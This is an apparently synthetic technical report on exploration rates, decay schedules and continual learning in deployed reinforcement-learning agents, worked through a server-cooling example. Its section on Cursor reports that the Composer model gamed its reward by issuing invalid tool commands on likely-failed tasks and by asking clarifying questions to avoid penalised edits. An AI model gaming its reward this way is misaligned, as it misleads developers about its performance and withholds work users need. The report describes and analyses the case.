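# Exploration rates in deployed learning agents: lowering them, raising them again, and the risk of mistakes that cannot be undone

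## What exploration is, and why deployed agents stop doing it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave from numerical rewards rather than from correct answers. The reward after each action measures how well that action did, but doesn't show how well another would have done. Sutton and Barto (2018), in their widely used textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the agent therefore needs to explore, because it has to try other actions to find out whether they are better.

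An exploratory action is one the agent takes to gain information, not because it currently rates that action best. The exploration rate is the share of its decisions that are exploratory. Engineers usually start the rate high and lower it as the agent learns, a practice known as decay, so a long-running agent may explore very rarely or never. This does little harm while the agent's environment stays the same. If the environment changes, the agent may continue behaviour that is no longer the best available, and it may get no evidence of this from its own experience.

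### Learning from reward

The running example is a controller that sets the cooling of a server room. Every ten minutes, 144 times a day, it picks one of five settings, from 1 (weakest) to 5 (strongest). Most poor choices waste energy, but a few can destroy equipment, such as choosing the weakest setting while every server runs at full load. The example and its numbers are invented.

The state is whatever the agent can observe about its situation when it decides. Here that might be the room temperature, the load on the servers and the weather outside. The action is the setting it picks. The reward might be a number that falls as energy use rises, and falls steeply if the room overheats. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns each state an action or a probability for each action.

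Reward is immediate, and an agent that considered only the next reward would do badly. Setting 1 saves energy over the next ten minutes, but if the room warms up and the controller then has to cool hard for an hour, it saves no energy overall. So the agent works with values. The value of an action in a given state is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on if it takes the action. The agent does not know these values and has to estimate them.

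Estimation is easiest to follow when there is only one state, a case known as the multi-armed bandit problem after the slot machine. There the value of an action is simply its average reward, and the obvious estimate is the average of the rewards so far. After the nth try of an action, the agent can update that average without storing the old rewards:

new estimate = old estimate + (1/n) × (latest reward − old estimate)

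When rewards may change over time, Sutton and Barto replace the step size 1/n with a constant such as 0.1, so that recent rewards count more than old ones. With either step size, the agent updates an action's estimate only when it takes that action. If it stops taking an action, that action's estimate stays the same, even if it is wrong.

### How an agent settles on the worse action

*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) has an example small enough to work through by hand. Each of two actions gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The better action gives 1 nine times in ten and the worse one gives 1 one time in ten, so their average rewards are 0.9 and 0.1. A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest estimated reward. Here, it tries each action once and then uses each action's average reward so far as its estimate. The first two tries have four possible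 outcomes.

| First reward, better action | First reward, worse action | Probability | What the greedy agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 | Takes the better action for good |
| 1 | 1 | 0.09 | Compares further and almost always ends on the better action |
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 | Keeps whichever action pays first, which is the worse one about one time in ten |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | Takes the worse action for good |

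In the last row the better action has an estimate of 0 and the worse one an estimate of 1, so the agent takes the worse one again. The reward is usually 0, so the worse action's average falls towards 0.1. It never reaches 0 because it includes a 1, so the agent never retries the better action, whose estimate stays at exactly 0. Jedor and colleagues put the chance of such a failure at at least 0.01. If the agent breaks ties at random, the third row adds about 0.009, which brings the total to roughly one run in fifty. The agent then stops improving although a better action is available, and it loses 0.8 per decision on average for as long as it runs.

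With more actions and noisier rewards, most runs end this way. Sutton and Barto generated 2,000 random problems with ten actions each and ran their agents on each problem for 1,000 steps. They drew the actions' true values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the rewards varied around those values with the same variance. The greedy agent earned about 1 per step, when the best possible was about 1.55. It found the best action in only a third of the problems. In the rest, its first samples of that action gave low rewards, and it never went back to it.

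Greedy choice can still be sensible in some problems. If rewards have no noise, one try of each action reveals its value, and further trials are wasted as long as the values don't change. A large number of actions also helps. Jedor and colleagues argue that when many actions are nearly as good as the best, a greedy agent quickly settles on one of them, while more careful methods are still making their initial trials. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) describes the effect as free exploration and suggests that greedy methods may be preferable in such problems. Five cooling settings are not many, though, and perhaps only one of them is good for a given load.

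### Two rules for choosing: ε-greedy and softmax

The usual remedy is to make the agent depart from its favourite now and then. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes ε-greedy choice as apparently the most widely used simple strategy in practice. With probability ε the agent picks among all K actions at random, each equally likely; otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate. Since the random pick can also land on the favourite, the probabilities are:

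P(favourite) = 1 − ε + ε/K

P(each other action) = ε/K

With five settings and ε = 0.1, the controller chooses the setting it currently estimates to be best with probability 0.92 and each of the other four with probability 0.02. In Sutton and Barto's ten-action problems, the agent with ε = 0.1 usually found the best action sooner than the one with ε = 0.01, but never chose it more than 91% of the time. The agent with ε = 0.01 learned more slowly but would eventually have performed better.

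An ε-greedy agent spreads its trials evenly over everything but the favourite, so a close runner-up gets no more attention than a hopeless case. Softmax choice weights the trials by the estimates instead. If Q(a) is the estimate for action a in the current state, then:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / [sum over all actions b of exp(Q(b)/τ)]

The positive number τ is the temperature. At a high temperature the agent picks all actions almost equally often, and as τ approaches zero it becomes greedy. According to the textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation*, an agent at a temperature of 1 takes an action about 14% as often as one whose value is higher by 2. At a temperature of 10 the figure would be about 82%, and at 0.5 about 2%. Softmax has no ε, so its exploration rate is the chance of taking any action other than the one with the highest estimated value, and that chance changes as the estimates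 move apart.

The right temperature also depends on the units of reward. If an engineer changed the controller's reward from kilowatt-hours to watt-hours without adjusting τ, the differences between the actions' estimated values would become a thousand times larger, and the agent would become almost greedy.

Both rules ignore how often the agent has tried an action. They treat a setting with a poor estimate after one unlucky try the same as one with that estimate after a thousand tries. This matters a good deal for dangerous actions, because softmax steers away from a harmful setting only when the estimate is already low, so either the agent has seen the harm or a designer wrote in the low estimate beforehand.

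### The price of exploring and the price of stopping

Regret is the reward lost by comparison with always acting as well as possible. In the bandit problem, let V be the value of the best action, and let Δ(a) be the gap between V and the value of action a. Then the regret over T decisions is:

R(T) = T × V − (expected total reward) = sum over all actions of Δ(a) × N(a)

where N(a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a. If the agent takes poor actions ever more rarely, regret grows more slowly than T and the loss per decision shrinks towards zero. Linear regret, which grows in proportion to T, means that the agent goes on losing at a steady rate.

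*Reannealing of Decaying Exploration Based On Heuristic Measure in Deep Q-Network* (Wang and Vinel, 2020) describes problems with both never exploring and exploring at a constant rate. An agent that never explores can settle permanently on a worse action. An agent with a constant exploration rate, ε, keeps choosing actions at random a fixed share of the time, even after it has found the best one.

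In the two-action example, an agent with a constant ε of 0.1 takes the worse action on 5% of its decisions and loses 0.8 each time, which averages 0.04 per decision, or about 400 over 10,000 decisions. The greedy agent, which never explores, loses only about 150 when averaged over many runs. But its losses are very uneven. Forty-nine runs in fifty lose almost nothing, and the fiftieth loses about 8,000. Someone who operates one controller in one server room gets a single run and cannot tell from the rewards alone which kind it is.

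Lowering the exploration rate ε over time lets the agent explore a lot while its estimates are poor and little once they are good. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) gives a schedule for ε that keeps regret from growing linearly. Such guarantees assume that the true values do not change, and Sutton and Barto warn that in applications this kind of assumption often fails or cannot be checked. They regard non-stationary problems, where rewards or responses to actions change over time, as the most common kind in reinforcement learning.

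How much a change hurts an agent depends on whether it makes the environment worse or better, as two of their maze experiments show. Both used Dyna-Q, an agent that builds a model of the maze from its own moves and uses it to plan a route. In the first maze, the short route closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened. The agent stopped receiving reward, wandered behind the barrier, and eventually found the new opening. In the second maze, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps while the old route stayed open. The agent never switched. Its model contained no shortcut, so further planning only made it less likely to look for one. Occasional random moves did not help either, because reaching the shortcut would have taken a long run of them in the right direction. A variant of the agent that earned a bonus for moves it had not tried for a long time did find the shortcut.

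Both cases can arise in the server room. If a fan fails, setting 3 no longer holds the temperature, the reward drops, and the controller's updated estimates lead it towards another setting. If a technician instead cleans a clogged filter, setting 2 would now be enough, but setting 3 still works as well as before, so the readings give the controller no reason to switch. With an exploration rate of zero, it doesn't try setting 2 again, and its estimate for that setting is still based on the clogged filter.

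### Reversible and irreversible mistakes

In many systems, a bad trial is a small loss that is over by the next decision. Sutton and Barto describe work on website offers that used records from a bank's campaign. For a month, the bank's site showed visitors one of seven offers at random, about 200,000 times in all. When an offer was badly chosen, the bank lost a click. Similarly, the controller that picks setting 5 on a cool night wastes energy for ten minutes and then chooses again.

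Other mistakes also take away later choices. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) contrasts video games, where an exploring agent can lose some score or suffer some damage, with the physical world, where a bad action may destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave. Its examples include robot helicopters that fly into the ground and industrial control systems. A cooling controller is one such system. This report calls a mistake irreversible if no later action by the agent can repair the harm. A burnt-out server meets that definition even though staff can pay to replace it, because the controller cannot repair it by changing the cooling.

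The bandit model cannot represent a mistake that cannot be undone. It offers the agent the same actions with the same rewards at every step, whatever the agent did before, so an error lowers the expected reward by its gap Δ(a) on that step and has no effect on later ones. The guarantees of learning have a related weakness. An ε-greedy agent's estimates approach the true values because the agent never stops trying every action. Q-learning, a common method for problems with many states, has a similar condition, which Wang and Vinel state as taking each action in each state infinitely often. If one of those actions burns out the servers, the agent cannot meet the condition without taking it.

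Amodei and colleagues point out that ε-greedy choice does nothing to avoid these dangers. The controller picks a destructive setting with the same probability, ε/K, as a wasteful one. They add that methods that stick to one unfamiliar course for longer could do more harm than scattered random actions. The agent in the second maze lacked this persistence. In the server room, ten minutes at the weakest setting might cause no damage, while three hours would.

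Random choices steadily reduce an agent's performance, and one of them could be ruinous, so developers have good reason to let the agent explore before they deploy it. In a simulator, wrecking a server does no real damage, and the agent gains experience faster and more cheaply than in a real room. Sutton and Barto wrote in 2018 that most applications at the time learned their policies this way. They cautioned that some environments are hard or impossible to simulate faithfully, especially those that depend on how people behave. They also wrote that deep neural networks were poorly suited to learning from a continuous stream of new experience, because new learning tends to overwrite the old.

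An agent that leaves the simulator can stop exploring in two ways. The developers may set its exploration rate to zero but let it keep learning. The controller then still updates its estimate for the setting in use, so it can react to the failed fan but not to the clean filter. Or the developers may give it a fixed policy, which is behaviour that nobody updates after deployment. The controller then learns from neither event, and it copes with the failed fan only as far as its training covered such a state.

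## Deciding whether a deployed system should go on learning

Exploratory actions are useful only if they lead to learning. An agent with a fixed policy that picks some actions at random risks mistakes without learning anything from them. Before choosing an exploration rate, engineers therefore need to decide whether the deployed agent should keep learning.

Developers have three main options. They can keep the policy fixed, replace it periodically with one trained on newer data, or let the agent learn in use by updating its own estimates or policy as it works. The boundaries between these options are blurred. Retraining every few hours comes close to learning in use, and an agent built on a language model can keep notes in an external memory and act on them later, although its network stays the same.

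Many well-known systems ran on fixed policies. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, list the backgammon program TD-Gammon, the Go program AlphaGo, and controllers for stratospheric balloons and experimental fusion reactors. In their view, this worked because the environments did not change, were easy to simulate, or needed the agent only briefly. GitHub instead retrains its coding assistant, Copilot, periodically. It trains dozens of candidate models a month and tests new models offline, with its own staff, and in A/B experiments, in which some users get the new model while others keep the old one.

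### What it means never to stop learning

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) calls a reinforcement learning problem continual if "the best agents never stop learning". The argument for learning during deployment rests on this definition.

To make this exact, they start from a set of behaviours that they call a basis. For the cooling controller, the basis could be every fixed table that assigns one of the five settings to each state. A learning rule selects a member of the basis after each new experience, so learning amounts to switching between tables. An agent stops learning if some possible course of events leads it to act like one member of the basis from then on. Let Λ be the set of agents available to the designer, Λ_B the basis, e the environment, and v(λ, e) the performance of agent λ in that environment. The problem is continual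 if:

every λ in Λ that maximises v(λ, e) never settles on a member of Λ_B

Whether a problem is continual therefore depends on the basis. Suppose the filter is sometimes clogged and sometimes clean, and the controller cannot observe which. No single table is best in both conditions, so the best agent has to keep switching between tables. If the engineers add a pressure sensor to the filter, one larger table can give the right setting in both conditions, and the agent could settle on it. Abel and colleagues accept this dependence but reply that the choice of basis is not arbitrary in practice, because computing resources and the agent's design limit which behaviours are available. The dependence is useful to engineers, since adding a cheap sensor may remove the need to keep learning.

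Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with ten mazes with different walls and rewards. The maze changed with probability 0.001 at each step, and the agent could not observe which maze it was in. One Q-learning agent updated its estimates with a constant step size of 0.1, while another lowered its step size to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size earned more reward on average. Both agents kept ε at 0.15 throughout, so the experiment measures how much reward an agent loses when it stops updating but keeps exploring at the same rate.

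According to *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), the performance measure that determines which agent is "best" in this definition is risk-neutral, so it gives no extra weight to rare disasters. An agent could be the best by this measure and still burn out a server now and then, if its average reward was high enough.

### The case for learning after deployment

Behdin and colleagues apply the definition to what they call measurable deployment, in which the agent lacks the capacity or resources to find an optimal policy but still receives a reward signal that shows how well it is doing. A checkers program that has solved the game does not qualify, because it has nothing left to learn. They argue that most real environments are too complex for any agent to represent fully, and that these environments also keep changing.

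| Source of change | Example from Behdin and colleagues | Possible example in the server room |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own actions | A recommendation system changes what its users like | Staff notice that the room stays cool and install more servers |
| The environment's dynamics | Hardware ages, seasons and markets shift | A filter clogs |
| The goals | People responsible for the system change their priorities | The operator wants to use less power in the evening |
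| New situations | A rare and very costly event that the agent treats as impossible | A heatwave exceeds anything in the training data |

They suggest that practitioners ask whether the system receives continuing feedback on its performance, whether its performance degrades without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. If all three are true, an operator who keeps the policy from changing is giving up performance.

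Their experiment, the Rusting Pendulum, shows how this loss arises. An agent has to swing a hinged rod upright and hold it there by applying a turning force, or torque. At each time step of length Δt, the rod's speed of rotation changes as follows:

new speed = old speed + (effect of gravity + effect of torque − b × old speed) × Δt

Behdin and colleagues made the friction at the pendulum's joint, b, grow roughly with the square of time, as if the joint were rusting. One agent learned throughout a single run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers copied its policy and ran the copy without further updates. The later copies did as well as the learning agent with an ordinary pendulum. When friction grew, the copies did worse because they had not learned to apply enough torque, while the learning agent stayed close to the best possible performance. The same pattern appeared across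 30 runs.

This is good evidence that a fixed policy can fail under steady wear, though the experiment is an easy case for the learning agent. Rust lowers the agent's rewards, as the failed fan did, so the agent has evidence of a change. The experiment includes no hidden improvement like the cleaned filter, and no danger, because a fallen rod can always swing up again. Behdin and colleagues do not report the agent's exploration rate, and they add that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

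### The case for a fixed policy

Developers can test a fixed policy exhaustively, list the ways it fails and work out the limits of its performance before anyone relies on it. Suppose the engineers divide the controller's observations into ten bands of temperature, ten of load and five of weather. The policy is then a table of 500 entries, each holding one of five settings, and they can check every entry to confirm that none selects the weakest setting at full load. A controller that keeps learning could in principle arrive at any of 5^500 tables, so a test of today's table does not cover next month's. The engineers would also have to test the learning process or constrain it.

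Learning also depends on a reward that may be late, missing or wrong. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which developers can measure thoroughly in a factory but gets only occasional feedback in a home. A worn sensor can also corrupt what an agent learns. If the thermometer in the server room began to read too low, any controller would cool too little. A fixed controller would recover as soon as a technician replaced the thermometer, while a learning one would first have to correct the estimates it had formed from the faulty readings.

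A deployed system may not need to keep learning even when its environment changes. Training on a wide range of simulated conditions can prepare a policy for many changes in advance, and periodic retraining can handle others. Both allow time to check new behaviour before it reaches the real system. Neural networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data, which is another reason for caution about learning during deployment.

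Behdin and colleagues answer these objections. They say that a fixed policy is not safer, because it either degrades or needs human intervention, and both carry risks. In their view, broad training gives the agent a better start, but the conditions it trained under still limit it. They accept that retraining can count as continual learning if the agent triggers it. However, people usually decide when to retrain, and the agent may lose performance while it waits. On unreliable rewards, they limit their claim to systems that have trustworthy feedback.

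Their reply on safety is the weakest of these. It shows that a fixed policy may not stay safe for ever, but they offer no measurements comparing a learning agent with a fixed policy that people monitor and replace, which is the relevant comparison. They point to the large literature on safe reinforcement learning as a sign that adaptation is necessary for safety, but it could equally be a sign of how hard it is to make adaptation safe. They also advise operators to keep a fallback policy ready in case the learner behaves unexpectedly, and warn researchers that average reward can be misleading where failures are irreversible. That warning limits their argument that "the best agents never stop learning", because which agents are best depends on how performance is measured.

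The condition that feedback can be trusted also matters more than it seems to. The energy meter in the server room gives a prompt and fairly reliable reading, but heat damage may shorten a server's life without showing any sign for months. The controller would then get reliable feedback on the energy it saves but hardly any on the harm it does.

### What happened at Cursor and Lyft

Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature predicts a developer's next edit and, if the model is confident enough, shows it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that it handles more than 400 million requests a day. The company rewards the model for suggestions that users accept. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If p is the probability that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion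 is:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

So the model does best to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Tab uses a policy gradient method, which lets the model act partly at random and makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. The method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases an updated version and collects new responses every one and a half to two hours. Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw far fewer unwanted ones.

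Because silence earns a reward of 0, the model can get stuck in the same way as a greedy agent. If it wrongly stops making suggestions in some situation, users have nothing to accept or reject, so it gets no evidence of its error. Only the randomness in its choices would lead it to try again. Jain gives no figure for that randomness.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process at Cursor for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands for a developer. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and tests it. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%.

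Composer also learned to earn reward in ways its developers did not want. At first, they discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid tool command. Composer therefore learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid negative reward. The developers corrected this by counting such commands as failures. Later the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. The rate of edits dropped until monitoring revealed the problem and the developers changed the reward.

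Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in simulation, because users who want to get work done complain. That is plausible for a coding assistant, where failures show up quickly and the company can see them across many users. It would be less plausible for the cooling controller if the failure were slow damage to the servers. GitHub ran into a milder form of the problem without continuous learning. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company now also counts how much of the suggested code users keep.

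Lyft's system, which matches drivers to passengers, is closer to learning in use in the strict sense. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how it estimates V(s), the amount that an available driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the following hours. When a driver takes a trip or waits, the system updates its estimate:

new V(s) = old V(s) + α × (fare + γ^d × V(s′) − old V(s))

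Here s′ is the driver's next position and time, d is the duration of the trip, α is the step size, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later earnings count for less. The fare is zero for a waiting driver. Every few seconds, Lyft uses these values to choose the set of matches with the highest total value. The team avoided deep neural networks, which it considered too opaque for such a critical component.

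Lyft could not test the new method by giving it to half its users, because both halves would have shared the same drivers. Instead, it ran switchback trials, in which a whole region alternates between the old and new methods. Azagirre and colleagues describe randomly choosing the method for one block of time, using the other method for the next block, and reversing the order the following week. They discarded data from around each switch. Requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, passenger cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the additional revenue at more than $30 million a year, and it adopted the method in all its regions in 2021.

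The Cursor and Lyft figures all come from the companies or their staff. Lyft's trials are more informative because they compared two methods in the same regions at matching times of the week. But the old method was short-sighted, not a frozen copy of the new one. The gain therefore combines the benefits of planning ahead and continuous updating, and the trials do not show how large each was.

The cases support continued learning where feedback is plentiful and mistakes do little harm. A developer can dismiss a bad suggestion in a moment, and a poor match makes someone wait longer. None of the cases tests re-injection, which means raising the exploration rate again after it has decayed. Azagirre and colleagues describe no exploration rate. Lyft's system may hardly need one, since passengers keep sending drivers to different places and every trip brings new data. A single controller in a quiet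 server room gets much less varied data unless it deliberately explores.

### Rules for systems that change after approval

In some fields the operator also needs a regulator's permission for changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) gives its current recommendations on planned changes to medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer describes in advance which modifications it plans, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA accepts this plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

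The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. After a substantial modification, a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes in a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, also requires the technical documentation to include these changes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, replaced a neighbouring paragraph but left this rule unchanged. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

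The same amendment counts software as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it serves only to optimise performance and has no bearing on safety. The status of a system like the cooling controller would therefore depend on what happens when it fails, for example whether overheating could start a fire. Even as a safety component, it would be high-risk by this route only if it belonged to a product that requires an outside assessment. Under either the American or the European approach, a developer who wanted a device to explore more after a change would do well to describe the trigger, the highest permitted rate and the tests in the original application.

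### A decision procedure for the cooling controller

The engineers can work through five questions in order.

1. **Could a fixed policy with better information do the job?** A pressure sensor would reveal a clogged filter, and a fixed table could respond to it. It would not reveal every kind of wear, or a new arrangement of the servers, so some need for learning remains.
2. **Is the reward prompt and trustworthy?** For energy use it is. For slow heat damage it is not. The controller may therefore learn how to save energy, but the engineers set the temperature limits themselves and keep them out of its reach.
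3. **Could a mistake be irreversible?** Yes. The engineers therefore block the weakest setting at full load, whatever the controller has learned.
4. **Would periodic retraining be enough?** This depends on how fast a fixed policy gets worse and on what retraining costs.
5. **Can someone check an update before it takes effect, and reverse it afterwards?** Here they can. The room changes over days or weeks, so an update can wait for overnight tests.

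A small calculation helps with retraining. Suppose that the daily loss from an outdated policy grows by an amount D for each day since the last retraining, that each retraining costs C, and that the engineers retrain every n days. The average daily cost is then:

D × n/2 + C/n

The average daily cost is lowest when n = √(2C/D), where it equals √(2CD). If D is €2 and each retraining takes €400 of an engineer's time, the engineers should retrain every 20 days, at an average cost of €40 a day. Learning in use would be worthwhile only if its own costs, including supervision and any damage, came to less than €40 a day. If the engineers automate the retraining and its tests so that each round costs €1, the best interval falls to one day and the average cost to €2 a day. Learning in use then loses most of its advantage, leaving aside the cost of building the automatic tests.

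The engineers should have this room's controller retrain automatically every night. They can test each new policy on recorded days and in a simulator, where they clog filters, shift sensor readings and run every server at full load. If a policy fails a test or performs badly the next day, the controller goes back to the previous one. If the engineers have no reliable simulator or no one to maintain the tests, a fixed policy with an occasional manual review would be better.

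Nightly retraining uses only data the controller has collected, so it would still miss the cleaned filter if the controller never tried setting 2. The engineers therefore still have to decide how often the controller should try the other settings.

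## Choosing how exploration falls as the agent learns

A falling exploration rate has to depend on something the agent can measure. The simplest measure is the number of decisions the agent has made so far, but the rate can also depend on how familiar the agent is with its situation or how well it performs. The choice of measure matters most when the agent has met some conditions often and others hardly at all.

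### Decay by time

A linear schedule lowers ε by the same amount at every decision until it reaches a minimum:

ε at decision t = max(ε_min, ε_0 − (ε_0 − ε_min) × t/T)

Here ε_0 is the starting rate and T is the number of decisions the fall takes. An exponential schedule multiplies ε by a constant factor between 0 and 1, as in *Reinforcement learning to design near-perfect acoustic absorbers* (2026):

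new ε = max(ε_min, old ε × factor)

The exploration rate reaches its minimum after ln(ε_min/ε_0)/ln(factor) decisions. With a start of 1, a minimum of 0.01 and a factor of 0.999, that takes the cooling controller about 4,600 decisions, or 32 days. The controller makes about 990 random choices in that time. With a linear fall over the same period, it would make about 2,300, because the rate stays high for longer.

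Experiments give little general guidance on which schedule to use. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) compared linear falls from 1 to 0.05 that took between 90% and 99% of the training period. The speed made no difference with 64 possible actions, but a slower fall helped with 1,024. *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) compared four formulas, and an inverse schedule had the highest average reward, but results varied substantially between runs. *Investigation of Automated Design of Quantum Circuits for Imaginary Time Evolution Methods* (2026) reports that exponential decay over the total number of training steps cut exploration too early. All of these results come from training, so they don't show how a schedule performs over years of use.

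For the bandit problem, a schedule exists with a proof behind it. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, set the exploration rate at decision n to:

ε_n = min(1, cK/(d²n))

The agent chooses at random for the first cK/d² decisions. After that, ε falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of the decision. K is the number of actions, c is a positive constant chosen by the designer, and d is a positive number no larger than the gap between the best action and the second best. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1.

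Under a constant rate, a run ten times as long contains ten times as many random choices, so regret grows linearly. Under the 1/n rule, each tenfold increase in run length adds the same number of random choices. If cK/d² is 500, the agent makes about 1,150 random choices between decisions 1,000 and 10,000, and about 1,150 more between decisions 10,000 and 100,000. A constant rate of 5% would give 450 in the first interval and 4,500 in the second.

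For regret to grow only logarithmically, the agent must also rarely mistake a worse action for the best one. Its random choices sample each action a number of times that grows like (c/d²) × ln n. The probability of a misleading average falls exponentially with the number of samples, so it falls as a power of n. If c is large enough, such mistakes become rarer than the random choices. Auer and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Lai and Robbins that regret in this problem must grow at least logarithmically.

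Suppose the controller had to learn from scratch which of its five settings is best for a single state. The engineers believe that the best setting beats every other by at least 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale.

| | c = 1 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Period of purely random choice | 500 decisions (3.5 days) | 3,000 decisions (21 days) |
| ε at decision 10,000 (day 69) | 5% | 30% |
| ε at decision 100,000 (day 694) | 0.5% | 3% |
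| Expected random choices in the first 100,000 decisions | about 3,150 | about 13,500 |

The theorem covers any positive c but guarantees logarithmic regret only for larger values. Auer and colleagues give c > 5 as a sufficient example. At c = 1, the last term in their bound on the probability of a wrong choice shrinks only as 1/√n, which allows total regret over n decisions to grow as √n. Between decision 10,000 and decision 1,000,000, a square root grows tenfold, while a logarithm grows by half. The bound is a worst case, so the controller might still do well with c = 1, and it would make some 10,000 fewer random choices in its first two years. The schedule in either column would be reckless in a real server room, because even with c = 1 the controller would pick the weakest setting about 100 times in the first three and a half days, whatever the load.

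The gap d is harder to choose than c. The engineers would have to know how much better the best setting is than the runner-up, which is what the controller has to learn. Wang and Vinel note that both the constant and the gap are unknown, which often makes an efficient schedule hard to derive. A cautious guess prolongs the period of random choice, because halving d makes it four times as long. The gap also depends on the reward scale. If the engineers stretch the scale tenfold to include the cost of a burnt-out server, a gap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.01. With c = 1, the period of random choice then lasts 50,000 decisions, or almost a year.

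Auer and colleagues tested the rule on seven problems with two or ten actions, running each for 100,000 decisions and averaging over 100 runs. They gave the rule the true gap, which no designer would know in practice. Even so, no single value of c worked reasonably well on all seven problems. The rule almost always did best when they tuned c to each problem, but its performance usually worsened rapidly when c was poorly chosen.

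### What a schedule must satisfy in the long run

A weaker but more general result applies when there are many states. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, set two conditions. The agent must take every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and its choices must become greedy in the limit. An ε-greedy agent meets the first condition if the sum of its exploration rates over all visits to a state grows without limit, and the second if the rate tends to zero.

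| Schedule | Rates add up without limit | Rate tends to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Constant ε | Yes | No |
| Linear fall to zero | No | Yes |
| Exponential fall without a minimum | No | Yes |
| Exponential fall to a positive minimum | Yes | No |
| In proportion to 1/(number of visits) | Yes | Yes |

As the third row shows, with a factor of 0.999 and no minimum, the controller would make about 1,000 random choices in total, however long it ran.

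Q-learning with such a schedule converges to the best behaviour if the agent stores its estimates in a table, lowers its step size suitably and works in an environment that does not change. Singh and colleagues show that ε = b/(number of visits to the state) qualifies for any b between 0 and 1. But the guarantee sets no limit on how long convergence takes. With b = 0.5 and the 500 combinations of temperature, load and weather from the engineers' table, the controller visits an average state 200 times in its first 100,000 decisions. It makes about three random choices there, fewer than the number of settings it can choose from.

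The conditions also have a drawback for deployed agents. Singh and colleagues write that an agent with decaying exploration adapts more and more slowly, while one that keeps exploring stays adaptable but never becomes fully optimal. They add that persistent exploration is useless once the step size has fallen to zero.

A falling rate can change which action is best. In one of their examples, an action leads towards a state where a random choice can reduce the reward. Without exploration, that action is worth 75.8 and the alternative 74.9. If the agent explores half the time, the action is worth 58.6 and the alternative 58.8. SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, learns the value of the agent's behaviour, including its random choices. A controller that used SARSA might therefore keep the room slightly cooler as a safety margin while ε was high, and give up that margin as ε fell. If the engineers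 later raised ε again, the margin would be missing until the value estimates adjusted.

### Decay by familiarity

If the first heatwave arrives in the controller's second year, a schedule based on total decisions will already have lowered ε to about 0.5%, even though the controller has never operated in such heat. Basing ε on a separate count of visits to each state solves this, because ε stays high in states the agent has rarely visited.

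Counts can also direct the agent towards the actions it knows least. The UCB1 method of Auer and colleagues has no ε. It adds a bonus to each action's average reward and takes the action with the highest total:

score of action a = average reward of a + √(2 ln n / N(a))

where n is the number of decisions so far and N(a) is how often the agent has taken a. The total is an upper confidence bound, a high but still plausible value for the action.

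Suppose that after 10,000 decisions in one state, the controller has used setting 3 for 9,000 of them, with an average reward of 0.8, and setting 2 for 100, with an average of 0.5. Setting 3 scores 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85 and setting 2 scores 0.5 + 0.43 = 0.93, so the controller picks setting 2. If setting 2 keeps averaging 0.5, the controller goes back to setting 3 after about 55 more tries. It would then retry setting 2 roughly every 300 decisions at first, and roughly every 3,300 by decision 100,000.

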